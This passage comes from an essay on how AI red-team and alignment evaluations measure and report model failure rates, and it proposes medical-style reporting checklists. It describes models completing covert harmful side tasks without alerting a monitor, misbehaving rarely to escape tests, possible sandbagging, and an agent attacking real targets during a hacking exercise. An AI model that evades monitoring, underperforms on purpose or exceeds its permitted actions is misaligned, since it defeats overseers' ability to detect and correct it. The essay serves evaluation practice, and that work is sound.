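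Test rates can also be too low. Before its incidents, Anthropic had never tested a model on a hacking exercise that had no permitted solution and mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality. An untested situation contributes to the deployment rate in the formula but not to the measured rate. Anthropic acknowledges that its pre-release audits gave no warning of misalignment this severe.

A model that wanted to avoid detection could also misbehave so rarely that a test would be unlikely to catch it. To find out whether its models could do this, Anthropic told three of them to take a harmless action, such as using a particular variable name, in 1% of coding tasks. A model following the instruction should take the action about 40 times in 4,000 attempts. When the models had to devise their own way of choosing at random, none of them took it. When the prompt contained a random identifier,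 Mythos Preview took it twice, Opus 4.6 eight times and Opus 4.5 nineteen times. The models seem to be bad at this for now, but the experiment didn't test whether they would adopt the strategy without being told to.

### From a failure rate to a risk judgment

Developers combine such results into broader statements about risk. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) argues that catastrophic harm from misaligned models is unlikely because the models probably lack strong covert abilities, known misalignment does little expected harm, severe and pervasive unknown misalignment is very unlikely, and safeguards would probably limit much of the remaining danger. According to the blog commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the company raised its rating for this risk from "very low" in its previous report to "low".

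In this argument, confirmed red-team failures are evidence about known misalignment. The claim about unknown misalignment rests partly on Anthropic's alignment assessment, so it depends on how many failures that assessment missed, which the confirmed failure rate does not measure.

In the April system card, Anthropic uses results from SHADE-Arena to support a claim about Mythos Preview's covert abilities. An agent in SHADE-Arena has to complete a harmful side task alongside ordinary work without alerting a monitor. Mythos Preview succeeded in about 4% to 5% of attempts, more often than any earlier model Anthropic had tested. From this and related tests, Anthropic concluded with moderate confidence that its monitoring would detect the actions needed for most of the harmful scenarios it considers. It listed reasons for doubt, including that the tests did not closely match those scenarios and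 that the model might have been sandbagging. The 4% to 5% figure is therefore only as reliable as the search for sandbagging, in which Anthropic confirmed one flagged case and did not report reading the unflagged transcripts.

The August report makes the same kind of claim about later models, and METR reviewed that part in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed that the risk was probably low, but mainly because of the models' limited capabilities and less because of alignment training or safeguards. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

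A reader can consistently agree with a report's conclusion and doubt the method behind it. A risk assessment, like a flagger, has a sensitivity, which is the chance that it would report a high risk if the risk were high. Suppose a reader initially thinks there is a 10% chance that the risk is high, and the assessment correctly reports a low risk 95% of the time when the risk is low. If its sensitivity is 90%, a report of low risk should reduce the reader's estimate to about 1%. If its sensitivity is only 40%, the estimate should fall only to 6.6%. Most of the reader's confidence then has to come from other evidence. For METR it came from the models' limited capabilities, which provide weaker support as models improve.

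Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and describe their review as relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or removed passages from it, but removed none. The internal version included examples missing from the public one, and these led the reviewers to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. People who read only the public version may therefore have been too reassured.

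### Borrowing medicine's checklists

Medical researchers faced similar gaps in reports on diagnostic tests and developed two tools to address them. STARD, first issued in 2003 and revised in 2015, is a checklist of what authors should report. QUADAS, whose second version dates from 2011, helps readers judge whether a study's design could have biased its results. It covers how researchers selected patients, ran the test, and established the true diagnosis, and whether every patient received the same checks. The table adapts both tools to red-teaming.

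| Question for a red-team report | What to publish | Medical equivalent |
|---|---|---|
| Who chose the scenarios, and how? | Their source, any tuning to particular models, attempts allowed | Patient selection (QUADAS) |
| What counted as a flag? | Flagger and version, prompt, cut-off, and whether the tester fixed the cut-off in advance | Index test (both) |
| Who gave the final verdict? | Number of reviewers, their employer, what they could see, how often they agreed | Reference standard (both) |
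| Where did each transcript go? | Numbers run, excluded, flagged, read, upheld and undecided | Flow diagram (STARD) |
| Did anyone read unflagged transcripts? | Number read, method of selection, failures found | Flow and timing (QUADAS) |
| How certain is the rate? | Two-by-two table, interval, unit of counting | Results (STARD) |
| Does the test resemble the use? | Differences in tools, safeguards and users | Applicability (QUADAS) |

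The flow of transcripts takes the least effort of these to report and is possibly the most useful, because the totals have to add up. Anthropic's categories for its 20 reviewed cases sum to 21, perhaps because one transcript appears in two of them, and a flow diagram would have made the mismatch visible. One sentence is enough for the worked example: of 10,000 transcripts, the software flagged 377, two reviewers read all of these and upheld 80, and they also read a random 962 of the others and found two failures. The estimated failure rate for these transcripts is 1.0%, with an interval of about 0.8% to 1.5% that allows for the small number of missed failures found.

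Completing a checklist does not make a result correct, because a bias still distorts the rate even when the tester reports it. QUADAS deliberately gives no overall score, since good practice in one area cannot offset a serious bias in another. The medical guidelines also fit red-teaming imperfectly. STARD was written for studies of test accuracy, while red-teamers usually have to establish both the flagger's accuracy and the model's failure rate from the same transcripts.

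### Reasons to publish less, or sooner

Developers have legitimate reasons to keep some evidence private. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that this evidence could help other developers advance faster. Gray Swan keeps its test items private so that they do not end up in training data. Publishing a monitor's miss rate for each type of attack could show attackers which types it misses most often.

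These reasons apply much more to transcripts, prompts and detailed error rates than to counts. An attacker or competitor gains nothing useful from learning that reviewers read 377 flags and upheld 80. When the evidence must stay private, an outside reviewer can at least describe what is missing. METR, for example, had the right to disclose whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether METR's findings depended on the redacted material. It also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

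A stronger objection is that careful review can delay a warning that people need. AISI detected its incident on July 28 and published its report on August 4. Anthropic's detailed analysis of the same model's behavior followed on October 23, and waiting for it would have delayed the public warning by 80 days. Testers also face pressure to finish quickly before a release, because the developer earns nothing from the model during the weeks they spend reading unflagged transcripts.

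Publishing quickly can also weaken a report. Anthropic attributes two weaknesses of its July disclosure partly to its wish to publish quickly. Its first search missed a set of transcripts, and the disclosure claimed that Claude had attacked real targets because Claude believed they were simulated. After further experiments, Anthropic decided that what the model had written did not justify such a strong claim, and it published the correction in September. A quick report followed by a fuller one seems better than a long silence, provided that the first report lists the checks still to come.

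The same reasoning can justify publishing flags that nobody has reviewed. If a flag suggests that an agent has broken into a real system, a one-in-five chance that the flag is right, as in the worked example, is enough reason to warn the system's owner. Other testers can also use unreviewed flags as leads. Lynch and colleagues published all 240 transcripts from their sabotage scenario, so anyone who doubts the judge model's verdicts can check them.

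Unreviewed flags become misleading once someone reports them as a percentage for a named model. In the worked example, 297 of the 377 flags are false positives. A tester who publishes flags early can avoid this by listing them as individual cases, labeling them as unreviewed, and waiting to report a rate until people have read a sample from above and below the cut-off.
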